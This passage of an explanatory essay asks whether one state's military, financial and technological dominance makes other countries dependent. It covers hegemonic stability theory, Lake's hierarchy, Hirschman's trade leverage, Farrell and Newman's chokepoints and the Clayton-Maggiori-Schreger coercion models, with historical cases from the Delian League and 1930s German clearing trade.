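# Military and technological dominance by one state: does it make other countries dependent, and would advanced AI deepen it?

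## What the dependency argument claims

A dominant power, or hegemon, is a state whose military, economic or technological weight lets it set terms for many others. Historians have applied the word to Athens among the Greek cities, to Britain in the nineteenth century and to the United States since 1945. Other states keep their own governments and the legal right to refuse the hegemon's demands. But many rely on it for protection against a neighbour, for the currency in which they trade, or for machines and software they cannot make themselves. Scholars and governments have long disputed whether this reliance takes away that right in practice. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has intensified the dispute, because companies in two countries, the United States and China, build most of the strongest systems.

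A client state is a formally independent state that relies on a dominant power for its security, finance or key technology. The term describes rich democracies under American protection as well as poorer states that lean on Russia or China, though it is often used as an insult. The protector usually relies on the client too, for bases, customers and diplomatic support. But the relationship may be one of asymmetric dependence, in which a break would harm one side much more than the other.

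Such dependence matters politically because it can give one state power over another. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to get a foreign government or company to do something costly that it would not otherwise have done. A state's defence against that pressure is its outside option, meaning what it can still obtain if it refuses a demand and loses access. The paper gives the example of sanctions on Russian oil and gas after the invasion of Ukraine, which have had less effect than they might have because China and India are large buyers.

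### The five steps

People who worry that one state's dominance makes others dependent seldom spell out their full argument. It has five steps, and evidence can support or undermine each one separately.

1. *Concentration.* One state holds far more than any other of something that many states need, such as armed force, a currency or a technology.
2. *Unequal reliance.* The others would lose much more from a break than the dominant power would.
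3. *Willingness.* The dominant power is ready to use that reliance, by threatening to withdraw what it supplies or by attaching conditions to it.
4. *Compliance.* Client states give way, or they drop in advance the policies that might provoke a threat.
5. *Loss.* They end up worse off than they would have been under a realistic alternative.

Any step in the argument can fail. A state may lead the world in a technology that others can buy elsewhere or do without. A supplier that everyone relies on may not exploit that reliance for decades, because its laws, its exporters or its concern for its reputation hold it back. And governments sometimes refuse to comply when threatened.

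Compliance is hard to observe. Clayton and colleagues take from political science a distinction between relational power, in which one government gets another to do a particular thing, and structural power, in which it shapes the whole setting, for instance by writing the rules of a treaty. Structural power can work without any government making a demand. If a finance ministry never considers paying for oil in another currency, for example, historians have no record of compliance to count.

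Most of the disagreement is about whether the client state ends up worse off. A dominant power can win a client's agreement by offering aid or market access, or by threatening something the client already has. A government that gives in to a threat has judged that better than refusing, but only after the threat was made. Accepting aid gains the client something, whereas giving in to a threat only limits its losses. Records of which countries complied therefore don't show whether they were harmed.

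The argument has little in common with Latin American dependency theory except the name. That school asked why some countries stay poor. Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who led the United Nations' economic commission for the region, argued around 1950 that exporters of raw materials lose ground because the prices of their exports fall over time relative to those of the manufactured goods they import. Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto, in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), looked instead at politics inside the poorer countries, where local elites allied with foreign capital. They held that industry could grow under such alliances, but in a lopsided way. This sort of underdevelopment can occur even if no single government can cut off supplies. Conversely, Germany and Japan rely on the United States for their defence but are among the richest countries in the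 world.

### The case for hegemony

One long-standing view is that a dominant state provides services that weaker states have good reason to want. The best-known version, hegemonic stability theory, grew out of *The World in Depression* (1973) by the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. He argued that the slump of the 1930s went so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. A stabilising power keeps its market open when others have goods they cannot sell, keeps lending abroad in bad times, and supplies cash in a panic. The political scientist Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that the leading state protects property and keeps the peace because it profits from the order, and that other states enjoy much of the benefit. G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001)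 added that weaker states have reason to trust such an order when a farsighted victor in a great war limits its own power through institutions. These give smaller members a voice and make the victor's conduct easier to predict.

In *Regional hierarchy*, the political scientist David Lake (2009) describes a bargain in which a dominant state supplies order, and subordinate states accept its right to issue certain commands and punish disobedience. Order here means security against violence, some assurance of property and an expectation that others will keep their promises. Lake calls the accepted right to command and punish "authority". Hierarchy increases with the number of a subordinate's actions that the dominant state may legitimately command, from full independence at one end of the scale to empire near the other. For example, a protector might have the right to forbid its client from allying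 with the protector's rival, but not to order the client into a war.

Lake reports that subordinate states spend a smaller share of their national income on defence than other states and are more open to trade, above all with fellow subordinates of the same power. Their protector is more likely to come to their aid in a crisis. They are also more likely to follow it into its wars, sometimes with no immediate interest in the fight, as nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into both world wars. Lake counts the lower defence spending, the trade and the protection as gains, and the wars as one of the drawbacks. Alliance scholars call the corresponding fears abandonment (being left undefended) and entrapment (being drawn into a partner's wars).

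On this view, the bargain also constrains the protector, which would lose its clients' recognition, and with it the right to command, if it failed too many of them. Neighbours under one protector also benefit from knowing that it restrains all of them. Even coercion can benefit the countries subjected to it. In a financial panic, each country does best by selling first, but all of them suffer when everyone sells. Clayton and colleagues describe how a hegemon can prevent such a panic by threatening countries that dump their assets and offering emergency credit to those that hold on.

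Hegemonic stability theorists often call what the hegemon supplies a public good, which in economics means something whose benefits a supplier cannot withhold from anyone. Safe sea lanes come close, but a supplier can refuse a defence guarantee, access to dollar payments or an export licence for advanced chips to one country while granting it to another. Duncan Snidal made an objection of this kind in 1985. The dependency argument fails for goods that really are public, because the hegemon cannot threaten to withhold them. When the hegemon can withhold a good, it has leverage, and the defence of hegemony has to rest on consent, as Lake's does.

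Consent becomes a less reliable basis for the arrangement over long periods. Both camps can accept that client states spend less on defence. Lake counts this as a saving, but a critic would say that leaving gets harder with every year in which the client does not build the forces it would need on its own. Lake's bargain restrains the protector only as long as clients could plausibly leave, so the same low budget may benefit a client in the first decade and leave it dependent by the fifth.

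### How concentrated capability is today

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion. Official foreign-exchange reserves, the foreign money that central banks hold, stood at $13.22 trillion in mid-2026, according to International Monetary Fund data in EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The Russian agency report ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026) gives the smaller currencies' shares from the same release. Currency shares in payments are usually measured with data from Swift, a cooperative whose messaging network links more than 11,500 institutions. Swift publishes these shares in its *Global Currency Tracker* (2026), and another Russian report, РИА Новости's *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического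 минимума* (2026), gives the October figures.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world military spending, 2025 | 33% ($954 billion) | 12% ($336 billion, estimate) | SIPRI |
| Partners in mutual-defence treaties | 36, or about 50 with the Rio Treaty | 1 | Treaty memberships |
| Currency's share of reserves, second quarter of 2026 | 56.7% | about 2% | EconoTimes, ПРАЙМ |
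| Currency's share of Swift payments, October 2026 | 51.3% | 2.95% | РИА Новости |
| Currency's share of trade finance on Swift, May 2026 | 82.5% | 7.0% | Swift |

The 36 American treaty partners are the other 31 members of NATO plus Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia and Thailand. The Rio Treaty of 1947 adds much of Latin America. China's only formal defence treaty, signed in 1961, is with North Korea.

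The American lead in military spending has been shrinking. The United States spent 3.2 times as much as China in 2024 and 2.8 times as much in 2025, and its share of the world total has declined since 2020. Part of the latest drop occurred because SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's own spending, and Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine in 2025. Nan Tian of SIPRI expects the fall to be short-lived, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, and Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. SIPRI also converts spending at market exchange rates, which probably understates China's forces because soldiers and shipyards cost less there.

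Alliances increase the lead. NATO members account for 55% of world military spending, and Japan, South Korea and Australia bring the total to about 60%. But concentrated spending does not by itself show that other countries rely on the United States. NATO's European members spent $559 billion in 2025, nearly three times Russia's estimated $190 billion. If they still cannot do without the United States, the reason must be something that spending totals don't measure, either particular things that only the United States supplies or the difficulty of making some thirty armies act as one.

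The dollar leads the yuan by about seventeen to one in Swift payments and more than twenty-five to one in reserves. The euro is second in both, with roughly a fifth, and most of the countries that use it are American allies. But the payment figures cover only messages on Swift's own network. Ding (2026) reported in *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* that Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, puts the yuan at 6% to 7% of global payments once China's cross-border payment system and banks' internal networks are included. According to РИА Новости, work on alternatives to Swift began after Western countries first threatened, in 2014, to disconnect Russia. Swift doesn't count payments that move to such systems, so its figures will tend to overstate the dollar's dominance where governments are trying hardest to escape it. But Swift's main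 figures also include payments inside the eurozone, and leaving those out raises the dollar's share for May 2026 from 50.7% to 59.1%.

The reserve figures need similar care because they leave out gold and dollars held by other parts of the state. In a 2026 World Gold Council survey of 76 central banks, cited by EconoTimes, 89% expected official gold holdings to rise within a year. Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that governments have been shifting dollars to state banks and pension funds without giving up the currency. Japan's public pension fund holds $986 billion in foreign assets, almost as much as the government's reserves of $1.1 trillion. A fall in the dollar's share of reserves is therefore weak evidence that countries have become less exposed to American financial pressure.

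### Why the argument is hard to test

Shares of spending and payments can be counted, but measuring loss requires a comparison with something nobody can observe. To know whether Poland or South Korea is worse off for relying on the United States, one would have to know how it would have fared if the United States had stayed at home. It might have been dominated by a neighbour, spent ruinously on arms, or lived in a calm region that never needed a protector, and the answer depends on which of these one assumes. Western Europe's long peace is similarly consistent with two explanations. Many scholars attribute it to voluntary cooperation, while Lake argues that in regions of this kind the authority of a dominant state produced the peace, at least in the early stages.

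Compliance is also hard to interpret, because allies often want the same things. When Australia joins an American war, it may be obeying, trying to secure future American protection, or pursuing an aim it would have had anyway. When a subordinate state joins its protector's war, Lake takes this as a sign that it respects the protector's authority, but a shared enemy would explain many of the same declarations of war. To tell these motives apart, researchers need evidence of what the client wanted before the protector made its demand, such as cabinet papers, parliamentary votes or a policy the client then reversed.

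Direct measures of hierarchy have the same problem. Ikenberry's review of Lake's book *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2011) lists among its measures the presence of American bases, exchange-rate links and trade dependence. These ties look the same whether the client state is content with them or has no alternative.

Selection effects, which arise when the cases we can observe are not typical, also distort the evidence. The most effective threats never reach the record, because the target gives way before anyone carries them out or even voices them. A tally of sanctions will therefore include too many stubborn targets and make coercion look weaker than it is. Countries also often seek a protector because they are in danger, so a simple comparison of clients with other states will attribute the effects of the danger to the alliance. Clayton and colleagues conclude that the field still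 needs credible causal evidence on what economic threats do.

Researchers can best study dependence when a dominant power abruptly changes its conduct for reasons that have little to do with the client state, such as an election, a court ruling or a dispute with a third party. They can then see what the client does and how much it pays for a substitute, which gives at least a rough measure of how good its alternatives were before the change.

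## Models and measurements of how dependence becomes power

Theories of economic coercion try to explain when a dominant power's demands would succeed and how much it could ask for.

### Hirschman and the power to interrupt trade

In an early study of the question, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman tried to explain how Germany had gained power over its smaller neighbours through trade before the war. He accepted the usual view among economists that countries trade because both sides benefit, but pointed out that one side may benefit much more and so have more to lose if the trade stops.

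He distinguished two ways trade strengthens a state. The supply effect is that trade brings in oil, metals and other goods that a war effort needs. The influence effect arises because any sovereign government can stop its own country's trade, so its partners have to consider what they would lose in a stoppage, even if nobody mentions one.

Large countries usually gain more influence in this way than small ones. Suppose a small country and a large one each sell the other $10 billion of goods a year. If the small country exports $25 billion in total and the large one $1 trillion, a halt in this trade would cost the small country 40% of its export earnings and the large one 1%, until they found other buyers.

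Hirschman thought that influence also depended on how painful it would be for the small country to adjust to losing the trade, and on who there earned a living from it. Farmers or mine owners who sell mostly to one foreign power have a reason to press their own government to stay friendly with it, so the foreign power may get its way without threatening anyone.

Adam Smith recognised that trade could make a country politically dependent. But as Clayton and colleagues recount, he expected free trade to run through many small channels, none of which would matter much if it closed. Hirschman measured how concentrated trade actually was between 1925 and 1938, using an index he devised. In its modern form, the index squares each partner's share of a country's trade and adds the squares. A country that divides its trade equally among four partners scores 0.25, while one that does 70% of its trade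 with one partner and 10% with each of three others scores 0.52. Economists now call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and mostly use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

The index ignores how easily a country could replace a partner, which is a serious gap in a measure of dependence. A country that buys all its wheat from one neighbour scores as high as one that buys all its jet engines there, although many countries sell wheat and very few make jet engines.

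### Hubs, chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman thought mainly about trade between pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman argue that a state can also draw power from its position in a network that many countries share. They describe a network as nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, joined by ties. In many economic networks, a few hubs have far more ties than other nodes.

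Hubs form for several reasons that have nothing to do with foreign policy:

- Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections.
- Some services become more valuable to each user as others join.
- Central nodes see more business and learn from it, which attracts still more users.
- Once most users share a hub, anyone who leaves alone loses contact with the rest, so a better rival has to persuade many of them to move at once.

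Swift, the payment-messaging cooperative, grew in this way, although banks founded it to avoid dependence. In the early 1970s, the New York bank that later became Citibank was developing its own messaging system. European banks and its American competitors feared relying on it, so they set up Swift in 1973 and put the headquarters near Brussels, away from the rivalry between New York and London. When Swift carried its first messages in 1977, it served about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it reached more than 200 countries and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. The United States has since used Swift for surveillance and, with its allies, to cut Iranian banks off from the network.

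These uses illustrate the two advantages that Farrell and Newman identify. The panopticon effect is a state's power to watch others whose traffic passes through a hub it controls. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The chokepoint effect is a state's power to cut others off from a hub under its jurisdiction. Britain had both advantages before the First World War, when London was the centre of trade finance and insurance and British firms dominated the undersea telegraph cables.

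A government with a hub on its territory has these powers only if it also has laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operator to hand over data or refuse a customer. Privacy law in the European Union, for example, limits how much data internet providers may keep, and so limits how much European governments can learn from them. When several governments have jurisdiction over a hub, they have to act together.

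Farrell and Newman compare finance with the internet to show that a state's power over a network depends partly on its domestic institutions. In finance, the United States and its allies could both monitor and exclude others, provided they agreed. The internet also has physical hubs, since about 300 cables carried 97% of intercontinental traffic. But in the 1990s the US government had decided to let internet companies largely regulate themselves. It could obtain data from them but had no institutions through which it could order another country cut off. A legislature can create such institutions later, though Farrell and Newman expect resistance from domestic groups who fear the government would use them against people at home.

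Farrell and Newman's account contradicts that of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who pioneered the study of interdependence in the 1970s. Keohane and Nye accepted that the United States looked like a hub, but expected such imbalances to shrink as other countries built connections of their own. The history of Swift up to 2016 fits Farrell and Newman's prediction better. But Farrell and Newman chose two industries in which users gain by joining the same system, and presented the cases as a test of whether their idea was plausible. They say it probably does not apply to commodities that many suppliers sell without shared infrastructure. Their cases therefore cannot show how much of world trade has chokepoints.

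### What a dominant power can demand

A state with a chokepoint still has to decide how much to ask for. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model this decision mathematically. Their main example is an American financial service that foreign banks can combine with a less efficient service at home. Events happen in three stages:

1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions that influence which services its own banks use.
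2. The hegemon makes each foreign bank an offer that the bank cannot negotiate. To keep its access, the bank must pay something, in money or political favours, and change how much it buys from each supplier.
3. Each bank accepts or refuses. Those that refuse lose access, and then all of them do business.

A bank's inside option is what it earns if it keeps access to the hegemon's service, and its outside option is what it earns without the service or the demands. The bank accepts the demands only if it would still earn at least as much as its outside option after meeting them. Economists call this condition the participation constraint.

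Suppose that a bank earns 100 with the American service and 80 with only the service at home. If the hegemon threatens to cut off the American service, the bank will agree to any demand that costs it up to 20. A hegemon that wants as much as possible therefore asks for 20, which leaves the bank with 80, the same as if it had refused. Because the bank agrees, the hegemon never has to carry out its threat. If the American service then improves and raises the bank's earnings to 110, the hegemon can ask for 30, and the bank still ends up with 80.

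The bank therefore wants the highest possible outside option, while the hegemon wants a wide gap between the bank's two options. To widen the gap, the hegemon may improve its own service, which benefits the world economy, or demand that banks use less of the alternative at home, which keeps that alternative small and inefficient. A company with a monopoly would normally raise its prices, but a government seeking leverage might instead subsidise exports so that other countries never build their own factories. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China could have this motive for subsidising its manufacturers.

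These results help to separate two comparisons that the dependency argument often combines. If the hegemon had sold its service without attaching demands, the bank would have earned 100, so coercion costs it 20. If the hegemon's service had never arrived, the domestic one might have attracted more users and worked better, and the bank might have earned 85. In that case, relying on the hegemon has itself worsened the bank's outside option.

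The finding that the target keeps only its outside option depends on the hegemon's strong bargaining position. An earlier version of the paper, *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024), considers a target with some chance of evading the punishment, for instance by trading through a third country. With a 50% chance of evasion, the bank in the example would keep 90. The threat must also be believable. Cutting off one small bank costs the hegemon almost nothing, but cutting off a whole country would cost the hegemon's exporters real sales. Clayton and colleagues note that a government might accept such losses to protect its reputation for carrying out threats.

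The model also explains why hegemons often pressure companies rather than governments. A European bank that drops a customer at Washington's request considers its own costs, not the effect of every other bank doing the same. By pressuring many banks separately, Washington may thus bring about a policy change that their governments would have refused.

A hegemon can also combine several threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of China's Belt and Road Initiative, which offers loans together with building projects and trade. A borrower that defaults risks losing all three, so China can safely lend more than it otherwise would. The borrower may benefit from the larger loan, but China can ask for political concessions in return. In this model the hegemon helps by enforcing agreements that no court could enforce, but it also does harm by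 steering other countries' trade in its own favour.

Pressure can spread to countries that the hegemon cannot reach directly. The United States urged European governments and companies to stop buying telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Each refusal to buy made the equipment less attractive elsewhere, because a network technology is worth more when more countries use it.

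### How much a cut-off would cost

The hegemon's leverage over a country is limited by what the country would lose without access. For a single industry, this loss is approximately:

**Loss = [β/(1−β)] × Ω × [−ln(1−ω)]/(σ−1)**

- **Ω** is the share of the buyer's total spending that goes to the industry, such as financial services.
- **ω** is the share of that industry spending that goes to the hegemon's suppliers.
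- **σ** is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers in different countries. The formula applies when it is above 1, and a higher number means easier switching.
- **β** measures how output grows when a firm uses more of all its inputs. It lies between 0 and 1, and at one half the first term equals 1.

The 2024 paper uses the simpler ω in place of −ln(1−ω). The two are close when the hegemon's share is small but diverge as it grows. The table gives both results for a country that spends 5% of its budget on an industry (Ω = 5%), with σ = 3 and β/(1−β) = 1. Losses are in logarithmic points, which are close to percentages at this size.

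| Hegemon's share of the industry (ω) | Loss with −ln(1−ω) | Loss with ω |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 0.75% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 5.8% | 2.25% |

Tripling the hegemon's share from 30% to 90% multiplies the loss by more than six. The ease of switching, σ, matters even more. If σ were 1.3 instead of 3, a hegemon with a 60% share could impose a loss of about 15% instead of 2.3%.

The loss a hegemon can impose rises fastest as its share of the industry nears 100%. In the same example, a hegemon with 99% of the industry could impose a loss of about 11.5%. If a rival supplier cut that share to 90%, the loss would halve to 5.8%, but a further reduction to 80% would only lower it to 4%. For this reason, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that an alternative with even a 10% share can protect a medium-sized economy from much of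 the pressure.

The yuan's small share of world payments, discussed in the previous section, shows that it is far from replacing the dollar. But by that argument, a country under American pressure needs only a workable alternative for its most important transactions. Clayton and colleagues cite Russia, which developed its own payment system after 2014 and withstood the sanctions of 2022 better than many expected. Russia's case is a weak test because the payment system was only one of its several defences.

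The formula applies after firms have had time to switch suppliers but before the country can build a new industry. The loss could be much larger in the first weeks after a cut-off, when contracts and software are still set up for the old supplier.

### Self-protection and the "fragmentation doom loop"

Governments that expect coercion can act in advance to raise their country's outside option, for example by subsidizing a domestic payment system or limiting the use of a foreign one. Clayton and colleagues call such measures anti-coercion policy.

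In the finance model, the best policy for a country acting alone is to ban the American service altogether and subsidise its own. The hegemon will take all the gains from its service, so using it brings the country no benefit. Using it also does harm, because every transaction on the American system is one fewer on the home system, which works better the more people use it.

But the American service also works better with more users. When one country leaves, the service becomes less valuable to the others, which gives them more reason to leave. No government takes this harm to the others into account when it decides to leave. The 2024 paper calls this process the "fragmentation doom loop". At its end, each country relies on its own small, inefficient system, and all of them are worse off than if the United States had sold its service without making demands and nobody had needed protection.

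How far the loop would run in practice depends on the finance model's simplifying assumptions. These are that the hegemon takes all the gains and that each country can build a system only for itself. A shared alternative, such as one for the whole eurozone, would lose less efficiency. If the home system did not improve with use, countries would have no reason to protect it and would stay with the efficient American service, but the hegemon would still take the gains. In the wider model, too, the best anti-coercion policy is narrow and concentrates on industries where scale matters. Because the first small alternative reduces leverage the most, Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much security with little fragmentation.

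The loop also gives the hegemon a reason to restrain itself. Suppose it promised the bank in the earlier example to take no more than 10 of the 20 it could demand. The bank would keep 90, and its government would have less reason to ban the service. The hegemon would take less from each user but keep many more users, and both sides could end up better off. Clayton and colleagues cite Ikenberry, who had made a similar point about victors in great wars. But the model assumes that the hegemon can keep its promise. An international organisation may hold one government to such a promise, but a later government can withdraw.

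### What a rival hegemon changes

The finance model has only one hegemon, whereas many countries today can buy from both the United States and China. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two hegemons that trade with each other as well as compete. Each makes an input, such as advanced chips, that both use to make a finished technology for sale abroad. In the model, "allies" are countries that can use only one hegemon's technology, while "boundary" countries buy from both.

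Each hegemon has to decide whether to sell its inputs to the other. The sale brings profit but also improves the rival's technology. If the two technologies are close substitutes, a better Chinese product gives a boundary country a better alternative to the American one and so weakens American leverage. The United States then has a reason to restrict chip exports to China and to press other countries not to buy Chinese technology, a policy the paper calls containment. If the technologies serve different purposes, neither hegemon gains much by weakening the other's, so they may accommodate each other and concentrate on profit.

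Boundary countries can benefit from the rivalry because a country that one hegemon cuts off can still turn to the other. The hegemons' demands also partly cancel out, since the United States asks the country to buy less from China and China asks it to buy less from the United States. When the hegemons accommodate each other, their demands may add up instead. But rivalry is not always good for boundary countries, because containment makes one of their two suppliers worse. Allies gain no alternative, since the model assumes that they cannot use the other hegemon's technology.

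The model probably makes the boundary countries look safer than they are, because it rules out ultimatums to choose one side or the other. Each hegemon can ask a country to buy less from its rival, but it cannot make its terms depend on whether the country accepts the rival's offer. Real governments do issue such ultimatums, for example through secondary sanctions, which penalise firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned target.

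### Estimates from trade and company data

The 2024 paper applies the simplified formula to real trade. Clayton and colleagues took data on goods trade from a database built on United Nations figures, and data on financial and insurance services from a joint dataset of the World Trade Organization and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For each country, they estimated the loss to each industry if American suppliers cut it off completely, then added up the losses. They did the same for Chinese suppliers.

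Finance supplied roughly 75% of American leverage over the rest of the world, while almost all of China's came from manufactured goods. An estimate covering only goods would have made China appear far more powerful than the United States. The estimates for 2021 show particularly strong American leverage over Canada and Mexico, and Chinese leverage over South Korea. They also show strong American financial leverage over Ireland, but Clayton and colleagues treat this result with caution because Ireland is an offshore financial centre and much of the recorded business only passes through it.

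The result for finance depends heavily on σ, which represents how easily customers can switch between financial services from different countries. Nobody has measured σ directly, so the paper uses 1.3, a value from research on how investors choose between countries' assets. The formula divides by σ−1, so raising σ from 1.3 to 2 would reduce the financial part of the estimate by 70%. Finance would account for slightly less than half of American leverage at σ = 2 and less than a fifth at σ = 5. The paper reports that measured American power drops sharply at higher values of σ.

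Trade statistics also measure financial services poorly, because they count the fees and margins that banks earn but not the size of the loans. Clearing dollar payments may therefore add very little to recorded exports, even though losing access to it could harm a country more than losing access to American fund managers. The assumed elasticity may make the estimate too high, and the under-recorded services may make it too low. The data are not enough to tell which error is larger.

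The 2026 version also estimates the leverage of coalitions. The United States and the countries aligned with it provide more than 80% or 90% of the financial services in many target countries, which is the range where leverage grows fastest. But this leverage depends on the coalition acting together. If European governments refused to join a cut-off, their banks would give the target an alternative, which would weaken the threat.

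Clayton and colleagues used a different method to look for pressure that never turns into a cut-off. They used large language models to search analysts' reports and companies' earnings calls, where executives often discuss measures that a government has only threatened. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, while Chinese firms reported spending more on their own research in response to American export controls. This is some of the more direct evidence of compliance, but companies have good reason to tell investors that they obey the rules and no reason to mention evasion.

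The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang (2024) looked for signs of leverage in how governments behave. They built a trade model that allows for disputes between countries and derived a measure of power from it. According to Clayton and colleagues, they found that an increase in one country's power over another leads to more negotiations between them. But more negotiations do not necessarily mean more concessions, and countries whose trade is growing have more to discuss anyway.

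In the 2024 paper, Clayton and colleagues also test whether countries trade more with those that vote as they do at the United Nations, using industry-level trade from 2012 to 2022 and allowing for distance and shared borders. Political closeness had a clear effect only in 2022. They take this as a sign that governments had begun to give politics more weight in trade. But Western countries also imposed broad sanctions on Russia that year, and those alone would have reduced trade between countries that vote differently.

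None of these estimates covers every way one state can pressure another. The 2024 calculation includes no services except finance and insurance, so it leaves out software and cloud computing. It assumes that the hegemon stops selling, and so ignores its power to stop buying or to freeze foreign reserves. It also counts only the target's loss, although asymmetric dependence is a comparison between the two sides. A threat that would hurt the hegemon almost as much as the target is less believable than the figures suggest.

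The largest omission is military protection. Clayton and colleagues say they set military questions aside, and a defence guarantee has no price that could appear in trade data. For South Korea, the estimates show strong Chinese leverage because of trade in goods, but leave out the treaty that commits the United States to defend the country and the troops it keeps there. Clayton and colleagues' reasoning about joint threats implies that a state that provides protection and controls finance can demand more than a state that only controls finance. The estimates therefore probably understate American leverage over treaty allies, perhaps by a wide margin.

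## Historical cases from Athens to the Siberian pipeline

Trade data can suggest what a cut-off might cost, but not how governments behave when they face one. In each of the five cases below, a dominant power controlled something its weaker partners relied on and tried to use that control.

### Athens and the Delian League

In 478 BC, two years after the Greeks beat the Persian fleet at Salamis, Athens and many cities around the Aegean formed an alliance to continue the war. Historians call it the Delian League because its treasury was on the island of Delos. Athens commanded the expeditions and decided which members would provide warships and which would pay money instead. The payments totaled 460 talents of silver in the first year, according to an old translation of the main Greek account, available in the online library Perseus. At later rates of pay, one talent kept a warship's crew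 at sea for about a month.

That account comes from *History of the Peloponnesian War*, which the Athenian general Thucydides (1914) wrote in the late fifth century BC and Richard Crawley translated. Thucydides describes how members lost the ability to leave. Athens was strict about arrears and many allies disliked long service away from home, so most of them arranged to pay money instead of sending ships. Athens spent the money on its own navy, so a city that later rebelled had no fleet or experience of war and faced a navy that its own payments had helped build. Thucydides blames the allies for this.

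Naxos, an island city, left the alliance around 470 BC. Athens besieged it and forced it back in, the first time Athens had subjugated an ally. In about 465 BC Thasos revolted over a mine and some trading posts on the opposite coast. The Athenians defeated its ships, landed and began a siege. The Thasians asked Sparta to invade Athenian territory, and the Spartans secretly agreed, but an earthquake and a revolt of their serfs kept them at home. Thasos surrendered in the third year. It had to pull down its walls, give up its fleet and the mine, and pay tribute from then on.

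Thasos does not fit Thucydides' explanation very well, because it still had a navy when it rebelled and lost its ships in defeat, not because its citizens preferred to stay at home. Samos also had a large fleet when it revolted in 440 BC, and it held out for about nine months before losing its ships too. When Athens went to war with Sparta in 431 BC, only Chios and the cities of Lesbos still supplied ships. Both processes probably reduced the number, since paying instead of serving left most members unable to resist, and Athens disarmed the stronger ones after they revolted.

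In 454 BC the Athenians moved the treasury from Delos to Athens. From then on they gave a sixtieth of each payment to their own goddess, Athena, and recorded these gifts on stone. They kept collecting payments after large-scale fighting with Persia stopped around the middle of the century. According to the later Greek writer Plutarch, Athenian critics complained that the allies' war money was paying for the city's temples.

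The Athenian case supports the first four steps of the dependency argument: Athens's navy was far ahead, its allies could not replace it, Athens was ready to use force, and most cities obeyed. It is harder to say whether the allies were worse off as a result. The historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix argued in *The Character of the Athenian Empire* (1954) that ordinary people in many allied cities preferred Athens to the local oligarchs who would have replaced its supporters. The allies' later conduct gives some support to both sides. Several important cities revolted in 412 BC, soon after Athens had lost a great fleet in Sicily, when Sparta and Persia offered them an alternative. But in 378 BC many Aegean cities joined a second Athenian alliance, this time against Sparta. Its founding decree promised them no tribute, no garrisons and no interference in their constitutions, so they evidently valued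 Athenian protection but had learned to refuse those terms.

### Germany and south-eastern Europe in the 1930s

A banking crisis in 1931 drained Germany of gold and foreign currency. The government rationed what was left and developed a way of trading without either, called bilateral clearing. A German company that bought Bulgarian tobacco paid marks into an account at the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. Bulgaria's central bank then paid the exporter in leva. Bulgarians who bought German machinery paid leva to their own central bank, and the two banks offset the totals.

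When Germany bought more from a trading partner than it sold to it, the partner built up a balance of marks that it could spend only on German goods. *Small State Autonomy in Hierarchical Regimes* (Asenova, 2013) reproduces trade figures for Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia. Between 1934 and 1937, Germany bought about 243 million marks' worth more from the six countries than it sold to them, roughly an eighth of its purchases from them, so these poor farming countries were in effect lending to an industrial one.

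Meanwhile Germany's share of their trade grew.

| Country | Exports to Germany, 1925–29 | Exports to Germany, 1936 | Exports to Germany, 1938 | Imports from Germany, 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 26.1% | 47.6% | 63.4% | 57.8% |
| Greece | 21.2% | 35.5% | 43.1% | 31.9% |
| Hungary | – | – | 50.1% | 48.3% |
| Romania | 17.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Yugoslavia | 8.8% | 23.7% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

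Asenova took the 1938 figures from a different study, and they may include Austria, which Germany annexed that March, so the last jump may partly reflect the change in borders. Even so, Germany took well over half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports.

Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether Germany exploited its trading partners. In 1938 Paul Einzig, a financial journalist in London, accused it of taking goods on credit, delaying payment and reselling some of the goods abroad for hard currency, which undercut the countries that had produced them. In 1979 Larry Neal used price data to argue nearly the opposite, that Germany had paid its partners relatively well. Romania's terms of trade with Germany, meaning the price of its exports relative to its imports, rose from 54 in 1934 to 77 in 1937 on a scale where 1929 is 100. Neal also pointed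 out that these prices were in "funny money", since a high price in marks is worth less when the marks buy only what Germany chooses to sell.

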